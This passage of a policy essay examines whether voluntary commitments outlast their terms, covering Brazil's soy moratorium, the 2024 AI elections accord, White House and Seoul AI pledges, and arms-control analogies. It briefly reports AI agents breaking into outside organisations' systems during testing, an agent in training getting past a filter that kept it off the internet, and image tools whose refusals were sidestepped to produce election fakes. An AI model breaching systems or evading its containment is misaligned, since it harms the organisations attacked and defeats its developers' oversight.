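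The pact had no end date when its members withdrew, so strictly speaking it did not lapse. It had survived repeated expiry dates in its first decade, but it collapsed within days once members had to pay to stay in it.

On 12 August the Supreme Court upheld the tax laws of Mato Grosso and a neighbouring state, Rondônia, but declared the pact constitutional and ordered an end to the cases against it. According to TNOnline, only the court's president, Edson Fachin, thought the tax laws unconstitutional. Dino reasoned that a state may set conditions for its tax benefits and that a company may still choose a stricter buying policy if it forgoes them. Three justices did not join the ruling on the pact. One of them, Dias Toffoli, considered the pact a cartel but thought CADE should decide the question. He objected that a small farmer who could legally grow soy on a piece of land could not sell the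 crop.

Rausch and colleagues reply that this affected very little land on existing soy farms, which had only about 60,000 hectares of forest they could still legally clear. They suspect that some of the opposition came from people who hoped to profit from clearing and selling land at the edge of the forest. This may be true, but it doesn't fully answer Toffoli, because a rule that costs the industry little overall can still be a serious problem for a farmer whose land it restricts.

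CADE permanently closed its case on 7 October, which removed the threat from competition law. The tax laws remained, and the traders stayed out. Ámbito's *Alerta ambiental* reports that Abiove's president, André Nassar, thought its members were unlikely to rejoin even after the court's decision. This sequence suggests that the tax benefits mattered more than the cartel accusation. The companies stayed while CADE was threatening daily fines that the courts soon blocked, left when the tax law took effect, and did not return when CADE closed the case. The prospect of damages claims worth billions of reais must still have made leaving more attractive.

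The default had also changed. Before January, a trader that wanted to leave had to announce its exit from a well-known environmental agreement. After that, a trader that wanted an agreement would have to persuade its competitors to join a new one. Four states had laws against such agreements and two more had bills pending, according to Valor International.

The shared monitoring system had made the pact cheap to run and hard to cheat. But embedding gave the pact little protection at that point, because a soy trader didn't have to dismantle anything to leave and had only to stop rejecting certain farms.

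Concern for reputation still has some influence on companies whose customers demand controls on deforestation. Most of the departing companies kept public commitments to reduce deforestation, and Abiove said they would maintain controls because European buyers require them. But in Superinteressante's *Fim de “moratória da soja” ameaça a Amazônia*, Reis points out that the European Union takes only about 15 percent of Brazil's soy. He expects traders to send Europe soy from land cleared long ago and sell the rest in Brazil and Asia without checks. A company could then keep its promise to European customers without reducing deforestation.

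### Deforestation since the traders left

Deforestation has fallen so far. Brazil's space research institute estimates that the Amazon lost 3,335 square kilometres of forest between August 2025 and July 2026, down from 5,731 the year before and the lowest figure since its records began in 1988, according to iG's *Desmatamento cai 41,8% na Amazônia e 23,8% no Cerrado em um ano* (2026). The growers' association had already told the Supreme Court that a fall in the first half of 2026 disproved the "alarmist" forecasts. Abiove replied that the fall reflected nearly two decades of results from both the pact and public policy.

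Neither side can prove much from one year of data. The traders belonged to the pact for the first five months of the period, and a landowner who changed plans in January may not have cleared anything by July. The government had also revived its anti-deforestation programme in 2023 and resumed fines and restrictions on illegally cleared land. Veja cautions that no single measure explains the fall and that the Amazon figure is still provisional.

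Rausch and colleagues expect the end of the pact to cause 1.4 million hectares (give or take 0.67 million) of additional deforestation over ten years, which is 1,400 square kilometres a year if spread evenly. Deforestation fell by 2,396 square kilometres in the latest year, so it could have fallen substantially even if the full predicted effect had already begun. If it had, the Amazon would have lost only about 1,900 square kilometres without the traders' exit. That would have been a remarkable improvement in a single year, so the full effect probably hasn't arrived yet.

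Comparing the Amazon with the Cerrado, which the pact did not cover, doesn't show whether the end of the pact affected deforestation either. Deforestation fell by 41.8 percent in the Amazon and by 23.8 percent in the Cerrado. A simple difference-in-differences calculation would therefore imply that ending the pact added 18 percentage points to the Amazon's decline, which makes little sense. Government enforcement may have improved more in the Amazon. And if the pact had been pushing some farmers into the Cerrado, its collapse would have eased the pressure there, so the Cerrado would not be an unaffected comparison group. A better test would track forest on land suitable for soy over several harvests and compare it with similar forest where growing soy would be unprofitable.

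## AI pledges with an end date or an end condition

AI developers have made several of the kinds of pledges described so far, but few are old enough to have ended. The clearest exception is an agreement about elections that covered only 2024. The United States voted again in November 2026, so it is possible to check which of the promised safeguards were still in place.

### A pledge for one election year

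On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, technology companies announced an accord against deceptive AI content in elections. PBS News' *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) named eight companies at the announcement, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and reported that twelve others, including X, were signing. The number of signatories later rose to 27.

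The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake what candidates or election officials look like, say or do, or that mislead voters about when, where or how to vote. The companies promised eight steps "through 2024", so the commitment ended on 31 December, ten and a half months after they signed it. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve*, written as the conference was about to meet again in February 2025, described a one-year term that was just ending. On either reading, the accord had expired by the time Germany voted later that month.

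The promises also required fairly little. The companies committed to "seeking to detect" deceptive content on their platforms and "working toward" attaching machine-readable information to realistic AI images, "as appropriate". Models intended mainly for businesses were exempt. One of the eight steps and part of another begin with "continuing", so the companies were partly promising to do what they already did. Adobe, for example, had already helped found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose technical standard attaches a record of origin to a file.

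### What the companies reported in 2024

In *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center, a voting rights group at New York University, reviewed what the accord's signatories said about their progress on three occasions. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, the accord's website published updates that September, and the Brennan Center wrote to all 27 in December. About 85 percent replied to Warner, fewer than half contributed to the website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. Across the three occasions, companies addressed an average of 66 percent of the eight commitments.

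Reviewers used each company's own account to rate each commitment as met, partly met, or showing no reported progress, and kept the best of the company's three ratings for that commitment. They did not check whether the companies' claims were true. They excused companies from steps that made no sense for them, such as content policies at the chip designer ARM.

This method measures disclosure more than conduct. In the September update, Google wrote one general sentence about supporting media literacy, and the reviewers rated that commitment partly met. They counted it as met based on Google's letter to Warner, which described specific programmes and €25 million of spending. According to the Brennan Center's *Appendix* (2025), about two-thirds of the lowest ratings went to companies that had not submitted a report. A company that worked hard on detection but did not report it would therefore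 have scored badly, while one that did very little could have scored well by describing it persuasively.

The review covers the period when the promise still applied, so even if every claim was accurate, it can show something about compliance but not whether a company carried on in 2025. The appendix records one unusual case, in which TrueMedia, a signatory that made a deepfake detector, ceased operations on 14 January 2025, two weeks after the accord's end date. TrueMedia had announced that it would make its technology open source, so others could keep using the detector after it closed.

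### What was in place for the 2026 midterms

Joint reporting seems to have stopped soon after the accord expired. The signatories' shared report, the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, covers February to September 2024, so it ends before that year's American election. The Munich Security Conference's web page on the accord lists no activity after a roundtable in February 2025. Just Security had urged companies to agree on a longer-term approach at that month's conference. In June 2026, 24 civil rights and election groups were still asking companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord for future elections, in Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), which suggests that the signatories had not already renewed it.

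Warner wrote again on 16 March 2026, more than fourteen months after the accord expired. Only nine of the 17 companies he addressed had signed it, counting TikTok's American business. In 2024 he had demanded to know how signatories were carrying out their promises, but now he asked the companies to adopt measures such as visible watermarks, channels through which journalists could have suspicious recordings checked, and a public database of manipulated media. Yet in the letter, printed in his office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026), he still counted the accord among "some of the only meaningful interventions" available before the midterms, so at least one senior legislator's expectations had outlasted it.

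Individual companies' practices are easier to follow than their joint work. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared the companies' public plans in June. Myers visited OpenAI's monitoring centre shortly before the vote and reported on it in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation*. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) described tests in which Ahmed and his Brennan Center colleagues asked chatbots and image generators for false election material. The table compares their findings with the companies' practices in 2024.

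| Company | During the accord | For the 2026 midterms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A small monitoring effort, mostly of text | Watermarks and origin data on images, a public checking tool, no political advertising, a monitoring centre from 29 October |
| Anthropic | A ban on election interference and campaigning, with tests before major elections | Similar bans and tests, banners pointing to voting information, its first election "war room" |
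| Google | Wider use of its SynthID watermark, and limits on election answers in many AI products | SynthID across its generative products, but Gemini answered election questions and its images had lost their visible watermark by October |
| Meta | Visible labels and hidden watermarks on realistic images from its generator, disclosure rules for political advertisers, fact-checking | Labels on AI advertising and detection of C2PA data, but no published election safeguards for its Meta AI chatbot |
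| Microsoft | C2PA data in its image generator | No updated plan found in June |
| ElevenLabs | Blocks on cloning the voices of major candidates | Election rules and some technical safeguards |

OpenAI and Anthropic did more in 2026 than they had under the accord. A lasting effect of their 2024 promise would not explain the increase. Their products had changed a great deal in the meantime. ChatGPT had about a billion users, five times as many as in 2024, and could produce convincing images as well as text. OpenAI would probably have needed a bigger monitoring team whether or not it had signed the accord.

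Google's and Meta's records are mixed. A visible watermark shows viewers that an image is artificial, while SynthID is a hidden signal that software can read. Google dropped the visible watermark from Gemini's images, but according to Bernard it was applying SynthID to all its generative products. Since the accord asked for machine-readable information, Google could have dropped the visible watermark in 2024 without clearly breaking its commitment.

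Meta's retreat was larger. In January 2025, a week after the accord expired, it announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme, though the expiry is unlikely to have been the reason. Myers reports that Meta and other platforms cut their election work under pressure from Republicans and, from 2025, from the Trump administration, which accused them of censoring conservatives. Bernard recalls that Trump threatened Mark Zuckerberg with prison after Zuckerberg made a politically neutral donation to support election offices in 2020. Unlike the furniture maker in the earlier example, which risked its reputation only if it went back to the toxic glue, an AI company in 2026 could also suffer politically for keeping its safeguards.

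### Safeguards that changed without a new pledge

Ahmed's tests are the best evidence of what the safeguards did after the accord lapsed, because they do not depend on company statements. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center presented six chatbots with false claims about rigged machines and illegal voting, and all six declined to endorse them. But every tool tested produced convincing fake images, including a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. When shown the fakes, most of the chatbots could not identify them as artificial, even when they had generated the images themselves.

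The refusals were often weak. When the researchers asked a tool from the video company Runway for a scene of someone tampering with postal ballots, it showed ordinary letters instead. They then gave the picture to Gemini and asked it to replace the letters with ballots, which it did.

In October the group repeated its image requests. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. ChatGPT had become stricter. It answered requests about election fraud with cartoons, and OpenAI had closed a gap that let users of a faster version of the product remove a "fictional" label from a fake memo. The elections accord had expired long before either round of tests, and the two products changed in opposite directions within a few months, so ordinary product decisions seem to have mattered more than anything the companies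 signed.

The Brennan Center did not run the same tests in 2024, so Ahmed's results cannot show whether safeguards were better or worse than under the accord. Senior Democrats evidently thought the safeguards had weakened, since on 20 October they warned technology companies of "backsliding", as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*.

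Companies that never signed the accord offer a rough comparison. The French developer Mistral had election rules and some safeguards in 2026, much like ElevenLabs, which had signed. xAI had no clear election policy, and its chatbot Grok told the Brennan Center that election disinformation was not on its list of forbidden activities. Perplexity, which also had not signed, opened an election information page in November 2024, but the page was inactive by June 2026. Among these few companies, signing was not a good guide to later conduct.

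The work on provenance, meaning ways of recording where an image or recording came from, is the most likely to have a lasting influence. Meta joined the steering committee of the C2PA coalition in September 2024, while the accord was running, and Google also joined in the period its 2024 report covers. A company that has built a shared standard into its products has to remove it to stop using it, which is a fairly ordinary form of embedding. The standard is also useful against fraud, so its use doesn't depend on interest in elections. However, the accord may deserve little credit, because C2PA was already recruiting members before it.

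California's AI Transparency Act has made it harder to tell whether the accord still influences companies. Since August 2026, the Act has required them to provide provenance data for the images they generate and free tools for detecting synthetic media. Because the law is now reason enough for a company to continue its provenance work, evidence of the accord's influence has to come from the nineteen months between its expiry and the Act taking effect, when a company could have dropped that work without breaking this law.

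### After the vote

Most early reviews of the 2026 election focused on whether AI had swayed voters. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found close to 300 AI-generated ads backed by more than $187 million, up from about $50,000 in 2024. Republicans sponsored most of them, and many of their candidates lost. The Cato Institute concluded in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* that AI disinformation had again failed to disrupt an election.

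A quiet election doesn't show that the companies' safeguards worked. Voters dismissed many of the advertisements because they were absurd. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) described one that showed a Senate candidate and his allies hiding inside a Trojan horse. The accord never aimed to stop such satire, and the Brennan Center had found that convincing fakes were easy to make. But two elections without a disaster may weaken the case for expensive monitoring, much as a long pause in testing weakened warnings that weapons would fail. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, drew a different lesson from a meeting of researchers held days before the vote. They reported a growing need for coordination among election officials, AI companies and civil society, similar to what the accord had promised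 for a single year.

One safeguard seems to have disappeared within about a week of the election. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) had 160 people ask ChatGPT political questions through their own accounts before the vote, and had 167 people do the same from 11 to 14 November. CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) reports that 78 percent of answers to people seeking voting advice cited Democracy Works, a voting-information group partnered with OpenAI, before the election and none did afterward. ChatGPT also named a candidate who better matched the user's priorities in 2 of 576 answers before the election and 34 of 616 after it.

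Some of this change is sensible, since a person asking in mid-November does not need to know where to vote. The researchers also changed some questions to the past tense, asking whom the user should have voted for, which alone could have changed the answers. The results are preliminary, but they illustrate Just Security's complaint that companies tie election safeguards to a period and miss important events outside it. If OpenAI did switch something off after the vote, it would have to remember to switch it back on for the next one.

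### Commitments that last until a law arrives

The commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 have an end condition instead of an end date. According to the White House document, the companies intended them to stand "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. Their promises included red-teaming their models (having people attack them in search of dangerous behaviour), protecting model weights (the numerical values that make a model work) and reporting publicly on what each model can and cannot do.

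The condition is hard to apply because the text doesn't specify whose regulations count or how many of the eight topics they must cover. California's provenance rules closely match the fifth commitment, under which companies would mark AI-generated audio and images and provide tools to identify them. One company could argue that this commitment has ended, at least in California, while another could argue that none of the commitments end until a federal law covers all eight topics. Both readings are reasonable, and nobody is responsible for deciding between them.

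The scope has a similar weakness. In the September version, promises about particular models apply only to models more powerful than the best one the company already has. They would not cover a cheaper, slightly weaker model, even if it was more powerful than anything available when the company signed.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined how well the 16 companies had kept these commitments. They divided the text into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. On each indicator, a company got a 1 if its own public documents contained enough evidence, and a 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest.

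The companies averaged 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, Anthropic second with 80, and Apple last with 13. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
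| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The top score is somewhat inflated because companies that make no audio or images received full marks for having nothing to label. Among the eight that do make them, the average was 84 percent, still the best result. The bottom score depends on Palantir, which has 100 percent in the results table but is listed in the paper's summary among the companies with zero. If Palantir gets zero, the average for weight security falls to 17 percent. Wang and colleagues also concede that a company may keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves, so companies with low scores may still have good security practices.

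The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had at least fifteen months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, this is the selection problem again, with the companies that found the promises easiest signing first. The same explanation could apply to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, which averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for all the other companies.

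Wang and colleagues gathered evidence only up to 31 December 2024, three weeks before President Trump took office, so their scores describe compliance under the administration that had asked for the promises. The scores do not measure how many of these practices the companies would have adopted without the promises, or what the companies did after the administration changed.

### What a change of government removed

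President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid the companies' commitments. A president can cancel a predecessor's order to the government, but the companies had made these promises themselves. Revoking the order also did not meet the end condition, because it brought no regulation into force. If anything, it made such regulation more remote. The voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not meet the condition either, because it is not a regulation.

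However, the new administration could remove the pressure. When Biden's White House announced the commitments, it promised to keep reminding companies of their responsibilities. After January 2025, the White House had no interest in doing so. Some of the promises also needed a partner in government. A company can keep testing its models under any president, but it can share findings with the government only if an agency still wants them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing information with the government, and they did so through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body. All 16 companies scored for joining a forum because they belonged to the institute's consortium.

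After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments. *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that Inflection AI and Scale AI gave clear assurances and that Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent more general statements about responsible AI or working with the new government. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

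These answers are a poor guide to conduct. In Wang and colleagues' results, Inflection scored 37 percent, Scale AI about 40 and Nvidia 50, all below the average, while Anthropic and Microsoft scored 80 and 73. A company that had done little could easily reaffirm its promises, and one that had done a lot may have seen no advantage in saying it still stood by a Biden programme. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told FedScoop that companies were unlikely to stop investing in most of the areas concerned. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute thought the commitments had never been "game-changing". If both are right, the practices may well continue, but mostly for reasons other than the promise.

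Scoring the same 30 indicators again would help, especially if the researchers included a company that never signed, such as xAI. If the signatories' scores fell after January 2025 and xAI's did not, that would suggest that White House attention was partly responsible for the signatories' earlier scores. Steady scores would show compliance rather than persistence, because on the most natural reading the commitments have never ended.

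### Canada's bridge to a law that never came

Also in September 2023, Canada's government introduced a voluntary code for advanced generative AI as a stopgap before the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill then in Parliament. Wang and colleagues list accountability, safety, fairness, human oversight and robustness among the code's subjects. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

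Companies that signed the Canadian code can interpret their promise in two ways. Read literally, they promised to act until a law applied, so the promise continues indefinitely because no law applies. But a company could also say that it agreed to cover a gap of a year or two before one particular statute, and that with the statute gone, it would be keeping an open-ended promise it never made. Amazon faced the same difficulty when Congress passed no law during its one-year pause on police facial recognition, and it extended the pause until further notice.

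When a bill fails, a company also has less financial reason to keep such a pledge. A hypothetical company spends $1 million a year on independent safety tests, and having them in place early would save it $3 million in hurried work if a law passed. If the chance of a law is 60 percent, the expected saving is $1.8 million, enough to cover nearly two years of early testing. If the bill fails and the chance falls to 10 percent, the expected saving is $300,000, which covers less than four months.

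A company that signed to prevent a law got what it wanted when the bill failed, but publicly abandoning the code would give legislators an argument for trying again. It might therefore keep the pledge and spend as little as possible on it. Companies that sell in Europe have a third reason to continue, because the European Union's AI Act is binding and requires much of the same work. So continued good practice in Canada could be due more to EU law than to the Canadian pledge.

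Drafters can avoid some of this uncertainty by giving a stopgap commitment both an end condition and an end date, as the WTO's members did for digital duties in 2024. A code that lasted for three years or until a law replaced it, whichever came first, would oblige its signatories to say publicly whether they wanted to continue, with the disadvantage that some would say no.

### The Seoul target date

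In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, each framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, explain how the company would keep its models below them, and describe the role of outsiders such as governments. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough.

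Only the promise to publish had a target date. It was also the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a document is public. An earlier pledge, made at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, had no deadline. Four major developers agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not yet given it the agreed access, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cites.

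Some of the Seoul signatories had already done what they promised, so the deadline put little pressure on them. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed days before the Seoul summit. Meta published its framework in early February 2025, about a week before the Paris summit. xAI published only a draft that month and finished it in August. The timing suggests that the deadline mattered to both companies, and that xAI released an incomplete framework to have something to show.

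The Seoul frameworks are easier to check after their target date than the corporate climate targets that came due in 2020, because a published framework contains thresholds and procedures that apply to each new model. A journalist or a former employee can compare the text with what the company does. A framework published in February 2025 could therefore influence a company's conduct long after the company had kept its promise to publish.

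Judging whether a company still maintains its framework is harder than confirming that the framework exists. The company may leave it on a website but ignore it, or keep it up to date by loosening it. Anthropic, for instance, rewrote its policy in February 2026, which would qualify as maintenance in a simple count of current frameworks, whatever the new version required. It would be useful to compare the thresholds in successive versions and look for a release that the company delayed or restricted because of them. Computer Weekly notes that companies may withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information, so evidence of such a delay or restriction may come mainly from the company.

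## How far the arms-control and corporate evidence applies to AI developers

The elections accord is the only AI pledge described so far that has run its full term, and one expired pledge is too few to generalise from. Arms control and corporate programmes supply a longer record, provided that AI developers resemble the governments and companies in it. The argument that they do runs as follows:

1. Restraint has outlasted its term where the parties could see each other's conduct, expected to keep dealing with each other, and had embedded the restraint in equipment, budgets or routines.
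2. AI developers can meet these conditions.
3. So AI developers' pledges can outlast their terms.

The first premise needs a further condition, that keeping the restraint doesn't suddenly become much more expensive. Brazil's soy traders shared a monitoring system and expected to keep buying from the same farmers, yet they left their pact within days of a state making membership expensive.

Few of the earlier cases meet all the conditions. Satellites monitored compliance with the SALT limits, and the two sides had a continuing relationship, but the limits were not much embedded. The 33/50 factories had installed equipment, but no rival was checking on them. The American pause in nuclear testing comes closest, because it has a monitoring network, continuing rivals and a large programme that replaces testing. It has also lasted longest, though presidents extended it instead of letting it lapse,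 and the United States may give up little by keeping it.

Several writers compare AI commitments with older kinds of agreement. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, judges the White House's AI accord of September 2026 by that committee's standards. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* compares the same accord to the audits that banks and manufacturers undergo. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, under which an international body would have to authorise certain AI development, is closer to arms control. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", a phrase that recalls the parallel statements of 1977. These comparisons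 are about making a commitment work while it applies, and extending them to expired commitments requires more evidence.

### What rivals can see

American satellites could count Soviet silos but could not see the warheads inside a missile. Outsiders can likewise see only part of AI development. A large data centre is hard to hide because of its size and electricity supply, but an outside observer can't tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Once a company releases a model, anyone can test it, as the Brennan Center did with image generators. It is much harder to find out whether the company watched the model closely during training or skipped a check to meet a launch date.

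Some organisations did not know that AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into their systems during testing in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. If the owner of a system can miss an intrusion, a rival developer is very unlikely to notice a lapse in the controls meant to prevent it.

Supporters of voluntary pledges would answer that companies can give outsiders access. Because companies know things about their models that regulators don't, National Law Review describes independent testing as a way to check management's claims without writing technical rules that soon go out of date. Some access already exists. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates them before release, according to GigaLaw's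 *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for permanent evaluators embedded in the companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman committed his company to having them, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

These arrangements would make training more visible to an auditor or a government, but reciprocity requires companies to learn whether the others are keeping their promises. Under New START, each government sent its own inspectors to the other's bases. An auditor who is paid by Google and reports to its board gives OpenAI no reason to think that Google is keeping its promises. A short public statement from each company, answering the same questions, would partly fix this without exposing trade secrets.

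Rules of presumption could also help, like the SALT II rule that counted multiple-warhead missiles by type. The draft treaty by If Anyone Builds It similarly presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the treaty's limits is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove the developer's intent. Companies could likewise treat every training run above a certain size as risky until an auditor certified otherwise. They would then need to verify only the run's size, which is easier to estimate from outside than its purpose.

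Visibility between governments is at an earlier stage. The Center for American Progress proposes that the United States and China set a date to tell each other how they are using testing and restrictions to slow frontier AI (the most capable systems). This would resemble New START's data exchanges but without the inspections, so each side would have to decide how far to believe the other.

### Six companies instead of two governments

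SALT had two parties, whereas six companies signed the White House accord. The repeated-game formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. With a discount factor of 0.75, restraint in the final year was worthwhile for two governments if the chance of it continuing was at least 33 percent. Suppose instead that six companies observe a restraint and that each will drop it as soon as any other does. From one company's point of view, all five of the others must hold. If each holds with the same probability *p*, independently of the rest, the condition becomes

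*p*⁵ ≥ 0.33, so *p* ≥ 0.80

Each rival now has to be about 80 percent likely to keep the restraint, compared with 33 percent when there was only one. The exact figure means little, because the calculation uses the payoffs of a two-player game and real companies watch and influence each other. But it shows how quickly a restraint becomes fragile as rivals are added, if one defector is enough to end it.

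Companies outside the agreement add to the difficulty. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Chinese developers were also unlikely to join an accord with an American president.

The soy pact is the best evidence against this worry. It had far more than six members and still worked for well over a decade, because they bought about 90 percent of the crop and a trader gained little by cheating. Restraint among many companies seems possible when they cover most of the market and gain little by leaving. AI developers might meet the first condition, since few companies can afford to train the most capable models, but they are much less likely to meet the second.

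A company's expectation of future dealings depends on how fast the technology changes. The six signatories will probably still compete with and buy from each other in five years, but the threat of retaliation deters a company only if its rivals will still be able to hurt it. A developer that believes a one-year lead would become permanent has no reason to fear retaliation after that year. The lead has changed hands often, which suggests that leads have been temporary so far. If AI systems begin to do much of the work of improving AI, leads could become permanent, and a promise of restraint would then be weakest when it mattered most.

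Rapid change also makes the terms themselves outdated. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applied its promises about particular models to those more powerful than any then released, and its examples of released models included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Three years later, many models outperform those examples, including some that nobody considers frontier models. By contrast, New START's limit of 700 missiles and bombers still means roughly what it did in 2011.

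### The cost of stopping and starting

Nuclear testing is slow to resume, which helps the American pause last. A government that stops testing also saves money at first and has to spend it to begin again. A paused training run can resume quickly because the chips, staff and data are still there. Suppose a developer has a data centre full of chips that cost $10 billion and will be obsolete in four years. If the chips sit idle, it loses nearly $7 million a day, or close to $100 million in two weeks. The loss would be smaller if it used the chips for other work, but it would still be under pressure to restart.

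So a pause in training is unlikely to become embedded in how a developer works. Safety practices have a better chance of lasting. Once engineers have built monitoring into the software that runs every training job, keeping it takes little effort, while removing it takes work that somebody has to justify. A contract with an outside auditor is easier to drop, since the company only has to let it run out. On this evidence, an AI developer that committed to both a pause and monitoring for a year would probably return to full-speed training soon afterward, but might well keep the monitoring.

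Competition law also makes the joint part of a commitment more likely to end than the part that each company can carry out alone. Rivals that jointly limit what they produce risk accusations of running a cartel, as the soy traders found. Japan's carmakers avoided much of that risk because their government ordered them to export less. AI developers that agreed to slow down together would have no such order. President Trump signed the White House accord, but it has no legal force and cannot exempt anyone from antitrust law. His support may make a federal case less likely, but only while he is in office. A company that decides on its own to hire an auditor or delay a model runs much less risk.

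### Rewriting a pledge that has no end date

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company's models need as they become more capable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier promise to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

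Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if safeguards were lacking had no end date, and the company dropped it in 2026 by rewriting the policy, as it was free to do. The promise did not lapse, and Anthropic did not break it. A promise that its author can revise at any time may in practice end sooner than one with a fixed term. If Anthropic had made the promise for five years, dropping it in 2026 would have been an obvious breach. This supports Koremenos's view that an end date can make a commitment more credible while it lasts.

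The change was a response to competition. If a careful company stops alone, less careful ones can overtake it, and the world may be no safer. The repeated-game analysis supports the same reasoning, since restraint that rivals don't return earns the lowest payoff. The case against the change is that a promise to pause matters most when the company is under pressure. A developer with a comfortable lead can wait a few months without losing it, so a promise that applies only then is close to a slack limit. Anthropic also has to judge the size of its own lead when it has a strong incentive to find it small. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

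Both sides have a point, but a company can avoid stopping alone without the new condition, which depends on who is ahead. Under a reciprocal condition like the one in the SALT statements, a rival can secure the company's restraint by matching it, whereas under the new condition the rival can do so only by falling behind.

### The pauses of summer 2026

AI developers were still pausing work voluntarily in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations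 during tests, announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Anthropic paused some training six months after dropping its general promise to pause. The companies acted because something had gone wrong, so the pauses are evidence that AI developers can stop for a few weeks without first committing to a date, but poor evidence that a pledge would make them stop for longer.

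A set of requirements remained afterwards. OpenAI had told its staff to stop any internal work on its Astra model that did not meet strengthened controls. When it released Astra in September, it limited the most powerful hacking functions to a small group of testers. This fits the pattern in Bangladesh and in the 33/50 programme, where equipment and repairs lasted better than conduct that people had to keep choosing.

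The requirements were not enough, however. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got past a filter that was supposed to keep it off the internet, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then announced a wider pause that covered training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Unlike the earlier pause, this one had no fixed length. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and only OpenAI could decide whether that condition was met. Days later it abandoned plans to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

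These decisions are hard to separate from the threat of litigation. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If the new controls are still in place in 2028, fear of lawsuits may explain them just as well as the companies' promises do.

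### The White House accord

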